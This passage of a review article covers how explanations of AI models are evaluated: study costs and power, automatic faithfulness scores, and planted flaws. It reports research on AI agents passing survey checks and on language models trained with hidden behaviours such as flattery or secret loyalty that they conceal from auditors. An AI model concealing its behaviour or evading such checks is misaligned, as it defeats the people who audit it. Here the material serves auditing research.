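| Hase and Bansal | 39 tests in ten conditions | 11 to 19 points |
| González and colleagues | 123 people in 12 groups | About 20 points |
| Abarca and colleagues | 20 people in two groups | 1.3 standard deviations |

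The figure for González and colleagues assumes a correlation of 0.1, 65% accuracy in the lower group and the 20 answers per person they used in their main results. They paid each participant $5.25 for about 20 minutes, or about $646 in total. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3, or £600 in total.

The last row is on a different scale because Abarca and colleagues compared ratings. For comparison, the average effect of explanations on decisions in Haag's meta-analysis was 0.09 standard deviations. Everyone in the DashAI study saw explanations, so it could not have shown whether they helped, however many people took part. It was mainly a usability study, and a small sample can reveal that people struggle with an interface. Sixteen of the 20 participants managed to generate and analyse a SHAP explanation, but with so few people, the 95% interval for the success rate ran from about 58%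 to 92%.

Baer and colleagues planned their sample size. They calculated that 50 people per group would give them 80% power to detect a drop of 8.6 points with a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. They assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points within each group, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct highlighting. The comparison between that group and the one with 85% correct highlighting had 80% power only for a drop of about 10 points or more. They observed a drop of 6.6 points and rightly called the result inconclusive. A small pilot study can improve the initial estimate of the standard deviation, although a pilot with few people also gives an imprecise estimate.

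### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study does not only miss real effects. When it does find a significant effect, the estimate is usually too large.

Suppose an explanation improves accuracy by 5 points, and a study has a margin of error of 9 points, about the same as many of Hase and Bansal's results. An estimate is significant only if it is larger than the margin of error, so the study will find a significant gain only about 19% of the time, when chance pushes the estimate above 9 points. Those significant estimates will average about 11.5 points, more than twice the true gain. In a study with 80% power, they would average about 5.6 points.

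Hase and Bansal measured a gain of 11 points for LIME on census records. If LIME's true benefit were only 5 points, a significant result from their study would still typically show a gain of about 11, so the study can't distinguish a true benefit of 5 points from one of 11. A researcher planning a follow-up should therefore not assume an 11-point benefit. A study designed to detect 11 points would need only about a fifth as many people as one designed to detect 5, but it would probably miss a 5-point benefit.

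### Experts, training and other costs

Lay participants are relatively cheap, but specialists are expensive and sometimes scarce. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a study that their group at Carnegie Mellon University did with Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. Professional fraud analysts reviewed real past transactions, and the researchers knew which were fraudulent. None of the three explanation methods tested, which included LIME and SHAP, improved the analysts' decisions compared with seeing only the model's score. The analysts had to take time from their normal work to participate, which caused what Chen and Talwalkar call "many logistical challenges".

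For the second project, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers, they first used a proxy task and substitute participants. An expert on peer review helped design the task. Most people who saw highlighting from popular explanation methods thought it was helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. The proxy task was easier to run, but Chen and Talwalkar caution that researchers must carefully consider whether such results apply to the real task.

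If an hour of a specialist's time costs $100, the two-group study in the worked example would cost $35,200, and recruiting 352 fraud analysts would probably be impossible. With only ten specialists in each group and a correlation of 0.1, the study would have 80% power only for differences of about 17 points or more, no matter how many cases each person completed.

Participants also need training, which researchers pay for even though it produces no usable answers. In González and colleagues' study, 15 of each person's 35 answers were practice, as were half of the predictions in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Sessions in the DashAI study lasted about an hour, and participants completed six tasks, such as loading data and training a model, before the five that involved explanations.

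Hase and Bansal needed students with a technical background because their explanations involved probabilities. Some of these students had to leave before finishing. If 20% of participants drop out, the researcher in the worked example has to recruit 220 people per group to end up with 176. Dropout can also make confusing explanations look better than they are, because the least able participants may give up and not be counted.

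Staff time is harder to estimate. Someone has to build the interface, obtain approval from an ethics board and check the data. González and colleagues, whose study collected about 4,300 answers, checked by hand whether participants' selections matched the model's answers, because people often marked slightly more or fewer words than the model did. In Baer and colleagues' study, two researchers each classified 200 written descriptions of the AI's rule, then discussed the 27 on which they disagreed.

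The model may also change before the study is finished. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed people in July and August 2025 to find out how many used AI to write their answers. By the time they finished the analysis, every major developer of language models had released new ones. Researchers who test explanations of a commercial model have the same problem, and may be unable to run the old version again to check an unexpected result. They can avoid losing access by saving the outputs they might need or by studying a model they can download and keep. Neither approach shows whether the findings apply to the newer model.

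### When participants use AI

Researchers who recruit online also have to check that participants answer the questions themselves. Some paste the questions into a chatbot. Others could leave the whole study to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to read the pages, click and type.

Xu and Malkin describe a 2023 study in which Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had used language models to summarise texts, a task that is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. But when Xu and Malkin ran an ordinary survey about drones and privacy in 2025, they suspected 83.7% of 49 MTurk participants of using AI, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific, another recruitment platform. They relied on signs of copying and pasting and on participants' own admissions, so the figures are not exact. The Prolific figure is based on four suspected users and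 has a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks, such as logic puzzles and instructions to choose a particular answer. This result does not show how many such agents were taking surveys.

Two studies from 2026 tried to count the AI agents answering online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests were useless because almost every agent passed or many people failed. The five best tests included unusual typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read, and a "reverse shibboleth", a question meant to expose an AI that answers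 too well. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these five tests, but every commercial agent with simple instructions did.

The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms. The failure rate on Prolific was 6%, which was not significantly different from the rate for people tested in person. It was between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% among MTurk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch. Some of these failures probably came from real people who pasted text or looked up answers.

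Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found fewer agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses from MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the detected responses looked like the work of older, simpler bots. They concluded that careless or dishonest people were a much bigger problem than agents. Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and created the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that outside researchers could not test the detector. Still, Zhang and colleagues used their own tests and also found a low rate on Prolific. The two studies are compatible if most of the failures Zhang and colleagues found outside MTurk came from people, not agents.

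Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the platform with the worst results, may no longer matter, because Amazon planned to close it at the end of September 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*). González and colleagues used MTurk for their study in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Even a moderate number of agents makes a study more expensive. Suppose 20% of the answers in both groups come from agents that ignore the explanation. A true gain of 5 points would then be measured as 4, and the researcher would need 275 people per group instead of 176, which adds $2,970 in pay across the two groups. If agents are better than people at using a written rationale, they could also make it appear to help people when it only helps language models.

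### Can researchers detect it?

An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent to pass four of them, and it did. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid people $1, so using it would have lost money. But cheaper agents are already available. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three ran locally on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, and two of the others cost less than five cents per survey. All nine failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Hidden instructions caught the three local agents every time but missed most of the commercial ones. A standard test for automated traffic caught two of the commercial agents every time but never caught some of the others.

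The agents' written answers differed from people's more than their timing or ratings did, so Rilla and colleagues recommend collecting and analysing written answers. But they measured the average difference between agents and people, not how reliably anyone could identify a single AI-written answer. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than chance when agents imitated particular respondents. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

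Studies of explanations often record only clicks, so they may contain no text to analyse. Asking participants to describe how the model works, as Baer and colleagues did, would provide some text and show what people had learned.

Preventing participants from using AI can have side effects. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were clearly poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people not to use AI seems harmless and may help. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who were asked appeared to use AI, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

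Video attention checks may be harder for AI agents to pass. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study by Çelebi and colleagues found that 98% of Prolific participants passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a short first study and inviting only the people who gave high-quality answers to the main one. This is a weakness in research on explanations because it removes careless people, who also exist among real users and may be the most likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Testing people in person avoids most of these problems but costs more and limits who can take part.

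### Ways to economise

The biggest saving comes from a within-participants design, also called repeated measures. If everyone in the worked example answered 16 items in each condition, differences in ability would largely cancel out. The researcher would need 78 people in total instead of 352, and their pay would fall from $5,280 to $1,170. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally. If the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, she would need 109 people.

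In a repeated-measures study, people carry over what they learn from an explanation to later items without one, which hides part of the benefit. González and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal for always showing the explanations second. Randomising the order would balance the effect of practice, but people would still remember what they learned from the explanations. Repeated measures are therefore better for testing whether an explanation helps with the case on the screen than for testing what people learn from it about the model.

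Preregistration adds little to the cost of a study. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues published their hypotheses, sample size, analysis plan and rules for excluding participants. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the best result, and so reduces the money other researchers waste following up false findings. It does not increase a small study's statistical power or correct a bad assumption in the plan. It can justify a one-tailed test, which would cut the sample in the worked example from 176 to 139 people per group. But some explanations do harm, and a one-tailed test for benefit can't show this.

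In a sequential design, the researcher analyses the data before recruitment is complete and stops if the result is already clear. Each extra analysis adds another chance of a false positive, so testing at *p* < .05 both halfway through and at the end raises the false-positive rate to about 8%. One common rule therefore requires *p* < .029 both times. With this rule, the worked example would need up to 196 people per group. If the true gain were 5 points, the study would stop at 98 people per group almost half of the time and use about 150 on average, 15% fewer than the original design. If the explanation had no effect, the study would usually run to the end and need 11% more people than the original design, unless the researcher also planned to stop if a benefit looked unlikely. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect. In this example, stopping for a benefit at 98 people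 per group would require an observed gain of at least 5.2 points, which is more than the true gain of 5.

When researchers share their materials, others can repeat the experiment or add another explanation method without building a study from scratch. Hase and Bansal published their code, data and models, and Baer and colleagues published their data, analysis scripts and the code for making the charts. But researchers who reuse materials also inherit any flaws in the items, and a series of studies with the same film reviews provides little evidence about other texts. Publishing checks for AI agents can also make the checks easier to evade. The only agent that evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests came from someone who knew what they were, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

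Finally, researchers can use cheaper tests to decide which explanations deserve a full study. Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with cheap, less informative tests and moving in stages to studies of real users. They suggest using machine-learning models in place of participants as one early screen. In the worked example, testing two methods instead of five would halve the pay from $15,840 to $7,920, before the cost of the screening. Like screening by ratings, these tests could reject an explanation that would have helped. To check for this, researchers would have to give people some of the rejected explanations too, which uses up part of the saving.

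## Can automatic scores or planted flaws replace user studies?

The cheapest way to screen explanations is to score them automatically, without participants. A program can score thousands overnight, and the results don't depend on anyone's beliefs or attention. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and check whether an explanation exposes it. They then know what a good explanation should reveal, which they rarely know with an ordinary model.

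### How automatic scores work

Most automatic scores for faithfulness use the same basic idea. If a word drove the model's output, deleting it should change the output. Suppose a model gives the review "A slow but very funny film" a 90% probability of being positive. Explanation A ranks "funny", "very" and "but" as the most important words, in that order, while explanation B ranks "film", "very" and "funny". A deletion test removes the words in the order each explanation gives and runs the model again after every step. The probabilities here are invented:

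| Words deleted | Text left by A | Probability | Text left by B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A slow but very funny film | 0.90 | A slow but very funny film | 0.90 |
| 1 | A slow but very film | 0.30 | A slow but very funny | 0.88 |
| 2 | A slow but film | 0.25 | A slow but funny | 0.80 |
| 3 | A slow film | 0.20 | A slow but | 0.22 |

The score is the average probability over all the steps:

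$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}f\bigl(x_{(k)}\bigr)$$

where *f* is the model's probability for its original answer, *x* with subscript (*k*) is the text after *k* deletions, and *K* is the total number of deletions. A lower score is better. Explanation A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.70, because B leaves "funny" until last. An insertion test works the other way round. It starts from an empty text or a blurred image, puts back the most important parts first, and rewards a fast rise in probability.

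Both tests assume that the model reacts to the missing information and not to the damage. But people don't write "A slow but very film", and the model may behave oddly because it has never seen such a text. The same problem arises when a program blacks out parts of a photograph. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the test favours explanation methods whose own calculations use the same filler for the removed parts.

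One remedy is to retrain the model after the removal. Researchers delete the highest-ranked parts of every training image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network has trained on images with gaps, the gaps should no longer confuse it. However, it may also learn to use clues that the original network ignored. For example, if researchers delete the word "funny" from every review, a new model can learn from "laugh" instead, and its accuracy will hardly fall even if the original model relied on "funny" alone. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) notes that a heatmap can also rank the most important regions wrongly and still do well on this test. It recommends also running the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked regions and removes the rest.

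Overlap scores compare the highlighting with a region presumed correct, usually a box drawn by hand around the object in a photograph. In the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its brightest point is inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the highlighting and the box share by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

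These scores assume that the model uses the object in the box. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a network may rely on something else. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on snow, so a faithful heatmap would have failed the pointing game and an unfaithful one that highlighted the wolf would have passed.

Scores for the same property can disagree. For example, an explanation of how a model classified the review "Funny, hilarious film" might rank "funny" first and "hilarious" last. Deleting "funny" may change the model's answer little, because "hilarious" is still there, so the deletion score is poor. But adding "funny" to an empty text may be enough for a confident positive answer, so the insertion score is excellent.

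### Do good scores predict usefulness?

Three studies compared automatic scores with human results for heatmap methods that researchers use. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs from the training data.

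For photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers checked whether people made better judgements when the heatmap overlapped more with the object. On photographs of everyday things, the correlation was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions. It was between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for another method on both kinds of photograph.

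This is weaker evidence against overlap scores than it seems, because only about two people judged each photograph with each heatmap. If people's true accuracy averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between photographs, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as only about 0.22.

Another of their results doesn't have this weakness. One group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. On everyday photographs, these heatmaps were about as useful as those from Grad-CAM, which is designed to explain the classifier. People who saw them made 72.1% of judgements correctly, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM, 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score, and 76.1% for people who saw similar photographs.

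Colin and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without explanations. They could look back at the examples while predicting. The table shows average accuracy for three of the six methods. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

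| Task | No explanation | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky, with a classifier that used the background | 62% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 60% | 56% | 54% |

Several methods helped significantly with the wolves and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a classifier tells two foxes apart by the shape of their ears, highlighting the ears doesn't show which shape belongs to which fox. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. That fits the theory, but the data come from only three tasks, which also differed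 in other ways.

The study also weakens the argument that researchers need automatic scores because user studies are too expensive. Testing one more method on one task cost about $50. But with around 30 people per group, such a test can detect only large benefits.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods using seven automatic scores, questionnaires and a test of understanding. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, looked at heatmaps for 12 classes of image and estimated how accurate the classifier was on each class. Guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps had barely changed in the 2018 test with scrambled networks, did best on four of the seven automatic scores. But people's estimates were closest with Grad-CAM, off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for guided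 backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

The automatic scores also gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did best on deletion and Grad-CAM did best on insertion, although both scores are supposed to measure faithfulness. Two scores for heatmap conciseness ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders, which could mean that the researchers interpreted one of the scores backwards.

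Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods, and so did greater overlap with the object. Several other scores went with worse estimates. There were only 12 classes, though, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. A few unusually easy classes could have produced several of these results.

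### Why comparing methods is weak evidence

If a method with good deletion scores turns out to be less useful than one with poor scores, faithfulness may not matter to people. Or the method with poor scores may be easier to read, since Grad-CAM produces soft patches of colour, guided backpropagation produces fine outlines and LIME cuts the image into pieces. The deletion score may also be a bad measure of faithfulness, or the methods may be too similar in faithfulness for the difference to affect anyone. A comparison of three or six methods can't distinguish between these explanations.

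Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only how correct the explanation was, without using a real model or explanation method. Each line chart was a random wandering line with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The line already had many similar bumps, so the added one was hard to find without help. The highlighting showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the class.

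For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. The highlighting looked equally convincing in every group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
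| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than with fully correct highlighting (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). These results are good evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an interval from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. Accuracy was only 1.9 points lower at 55% than at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

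Baer and colleagues' study doesn't show that people tolerate small errors in an explanation. Participants' accuracy fell by similar amounts when the explanations' correctness dropped from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, and at 70% their accuracy was already close to chance. The researchers think the pattern in their results points to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping. But a steady decline would also have levelled off at 70%, because there was hardly any accuracy left to lose.

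Even with fully correct highlighting, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, and 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong rule, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without working out why it mattered, or they may have had trouble putting the rule into words. Either way, a prediction test and a written description can lead to different conclusions about whether the same person understands a model.

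People's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 across the five questions. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. This is unsurprising at 70% and 55% correctness, where scores varied about as much as they would from guessing alone, so people probably differed little in understanding. The result at 85% is more informative because some people in that group did learn to predict well, but their ratings were still unrelated to their accuracy. About 40% of people in the two groups with the least correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

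Baer and colleagues knew the correct region because they had created it, so their experiment doesn't validate the automatic scores that researchers use in practice. A deletion score only estimates faithfulness, and a score of 0.7 does not mean that an explanation is 70% correct. The results of all four studies are compatible if faithfulness matters but current scores measure it badly, or if other differences between methods matter more. Every participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment also saw some highlighting, so it can't show whether poor highlighting is worse than none.

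### Planting a fault

Planted flaws give researchers a known answer about a real trained model. An early example is *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which trained models so that the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more to each model. Fifty online workers then tried to identify that concept from heatmaps. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

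In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted false clues in medical scans and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. For other models, the clue was stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model depended on the clue, the researchers added it to images from other classes. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue switched its answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

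Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty model was given a tagged image, but they often highlighted it for normal models too. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, four methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.88 with faulty models and between 0.73 and 0.81 with normal ones, so an engineer could not safely conclude from a highlighted tag that the model was using it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

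The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were warned about possible false clues. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced an answer. The table shows the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

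| Model and instructions | No explanation | Heatmap | Concepts | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, with warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Normal, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal, with warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the faulty model. That is a demanding standard. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concepts rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people doubt the faulty model, but people rejected it only when they saw both concept scores and a warning. The concept method also requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

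*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even when the clue is unknown. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect such clues. This method measures the explanations, though, and people may miss a difference that a calculation can detect.

### Looking for hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Adding a smiley-face sticker to any photograph made the classifier label it "bullfrog" about 96% of the time, and a fork in the picture made it classify the image as "cicada" about 31% of the time. Other triggers gave the whole image a different texture, such as jaguar fur.

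The researchers first gave 16 feature attribution methods images that already contained the trigger, an advantage an auditor would not have. Most of the methods still struggled to locate a sticker better than a simple edge detector did. The researchers then tested nine tools that create new images designed to provoke a particular answer, so the user doesn't need an example of the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 online participants, in groups of 100, who tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

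Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool, and none worked for the textures. Showing the output of all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. People did better than CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which the researchers had tried as a cheaper replacement for participants.

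Casper and colleagues caution that real faults may be harder to find, because training on planted triggers tends to create unusually strong links between the trigger and the answer. Having eight options also made the task easier, since a vague shape may be enough to pick a fork from a list but not to name one unprompted. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) addressed this by adding four secret triggers, which entrants had to identify using any method.

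### Hidden behaviour in language models

Researchers now often test explanation tools for language models in auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure whether a tool helps an investigator uncover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. They also tried simple methods, such as making the model write the user's next message, which can reveal information it has learned to leave out of its replies as an assistant.

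Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which do look inside, gave little benefit.

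Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. People have the same trouble with faithful explanations. Testing an explanation's content therefore can't show what a reader, human or AI, will learn from it.

The results also depended on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it or on example conversations. Among models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. A team that planted flaws in only one way could have reached the wrong conclusion about the tools.

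*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that had succeeded in auditing games also help with behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 was describing a short computer function and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools, which all read the model's internal activity, made the predictor's judgements better than those it made from the conversation alone.

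The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly described the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. This suggests that success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. But the task also differed, since it was to predict the effect of an edit rather than to find a hidden behaviour. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to use the same task for planted and natural behaviours.

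*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes making such tools clearly useful to AI investigators as an open problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a new method that briefly retrains a small part of the model to bring out planted behaviours, even when their triggers are unknown. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing methods.

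### What each test can replace

Automatic scores can replace people for some engineering questions, such as whether a new version of an explanation method still responds to changes in the model. They are also useful for finding explanations that need a closer look. They are a poor way to choose the explanation that will help people most, because choosing by score would have been wrong in the studies by Colin et al. and Kares et al.

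Planted flaws are better for comparing tools that auditors and engineers use to hunt for faults, as long as the researchers vary the flaws and include normal models. Normal models matter because most of the models or decisions that people check in practice may be sound. Suppose an explanation raises an alarm for 80% of faulty models and 20% of normal ones. If a study uses equal numbers of each, 80% of the alarms will be correct. If only one model in 50 is faulty, the share of correct alarms is

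$$\frac{0.02\times 0.8}{0.02\times 0.8+0.98\times 0.2}\approx 7.5\%$$

An auditor who gets 12 or 13 false alarms for every real one may soon stop paying attention. Researchers would not see this problem in a study where every model is faulty.

Participants in these studies also know that they are supposed to look for faults. A loan officer has applications to process and may look at the explanation only if a decision surprises her. A bank could plant a fault in a copy of its lending model, give officers a normal day's worth of past applications, and count how many of the resulting mistakes they catch with and without explanations. This would combine a known fault with realistic behaviour, but it would still be a user study and need as many loan officers as any other.

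## Can AI models stand in for human participants?

A simulated participant is a machine-learning model that takes a person's place in a study. It receives the same cases and explanations as a person and answers the same questions, at almost no cost. Researchers who recruit people online try to keep AI-written answers out of their data, but in simulated studies they use AI models deliberately and know which answers came from them. However, an explanation that helps the model may not help people.

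### Measuring the information in an explanation

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SimEvals. Before running a user study, researchers turn its questions into training examples. Each example pairs everything a participant would see, including the explanation, with the correct answer. For each kind of explanation, the researchers train a model on these examples and test it on new ones. The kind that leads to the highest accuracy looks the most promising.

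The trained model is optimized to find any pattern that predicts the correct answer, including patterns no reader would notice, so it does not imitate people. Its accuracy measures how much relevant information the explanation contains rather than how much of it people use. For example, if highlighting were only a code for the AI's output, the trained model would score perfectly on a test of predicting that output.

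Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with human results on three tasks. The first was forward simulation with census records, where the human results came from Hase and Bansal's students. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 online workers for each kind of explanation. In the furniture task, people saw an item's height, length and a model's estimate of its price, and said whether a longer item would get a higher price. In the faulty-data task, they said whether someone had tampered with a model's training data by replacing some high earners' ages with the average age. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature.

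| Task and explanation | Trained model correct | People correct (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward simulation** | | |
| LIME | 100% | 81.9% (± 8.8) |
| Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% (± 8.5) |
| None | 88.7% | 70.7% (± 6.9) |
| **Furniture prices** | | |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% (± 12.4) |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% (± 6.1) |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% (± 7.2) |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% (± 5.6) |
| **Faulty data** | | |
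| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (± 11.5) |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% (± 7.2) |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (± 5.4) |
| None | 67.3% | 40.7% (± 5.2) |

The explanations that worked best for the trained model also worked best for people on all three tasks. In the furniture and faulty-data tasks, the large gaps in the model's accuracy matched statistically significant gaps in people's accuracy. Chen and colleagues warn that smaller gaps may not appear in people's results.

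The forward simulation result is the weakest of the three. The trained model's input included LIME's explanation of the record whose output it had to predict, so it could probably infer the output from LIME's weights (label leakage). Hase and Bansal's students never saw an explanation of the item they were predicting. The margins of error in the human results are also wider than the difference between LIME and Anchor.

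The furniture task shows that people don't always use available information well. LIME's weight for length estimates how the price changes as length changes, so its sign nearly gives the answer. The trained model reached 93% after only four examples. Many workers also learned to use the sign, but others did not.

SHAP may even have misled people. With SHAP scores, the trained model did slightly better than it did without explanations, but people scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They did not do significantly worse than the group without explanations, though. A positive SHAP score for length means that the item's present length raises the estimated price. In pilot studies with fuller instructions, several participants seem to have misread it as meaning that a longer item would have a higher estimated price. A model trained on the correct answers can learn to ignore or even reverse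 a misleading cue, while people may simply follow it.

For this reason, a low score from SimEvals is more informative than a high one. If a well-trained model can't find anything useful in an explanation, people will probably struggle too. In another test, the model had to detect whether a dog-breed classifier had learned from randomised labels. It was right over 95% of the time when it saw the classifier's prediction, but only 50–65% of the time when it saw a heatmap. A researcher could reasonably drop the heatmaps from a study of that fault.

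There are exceptions, because people can use knowledge that is not in the model's training data. Ribeiro and colleagues' students recognised that snow was a bad reason for answering "wolf", but a model trained only on the study's examples might not have. Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals to inform user studies, not to replace them.

### Do language models rank explanations as people do?

Language models need no special training for a study because they can read the instructions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to use them as participants. It repeated a single user study that had compared causal and counterfactual explanations on familiar and unfamiliar topics.

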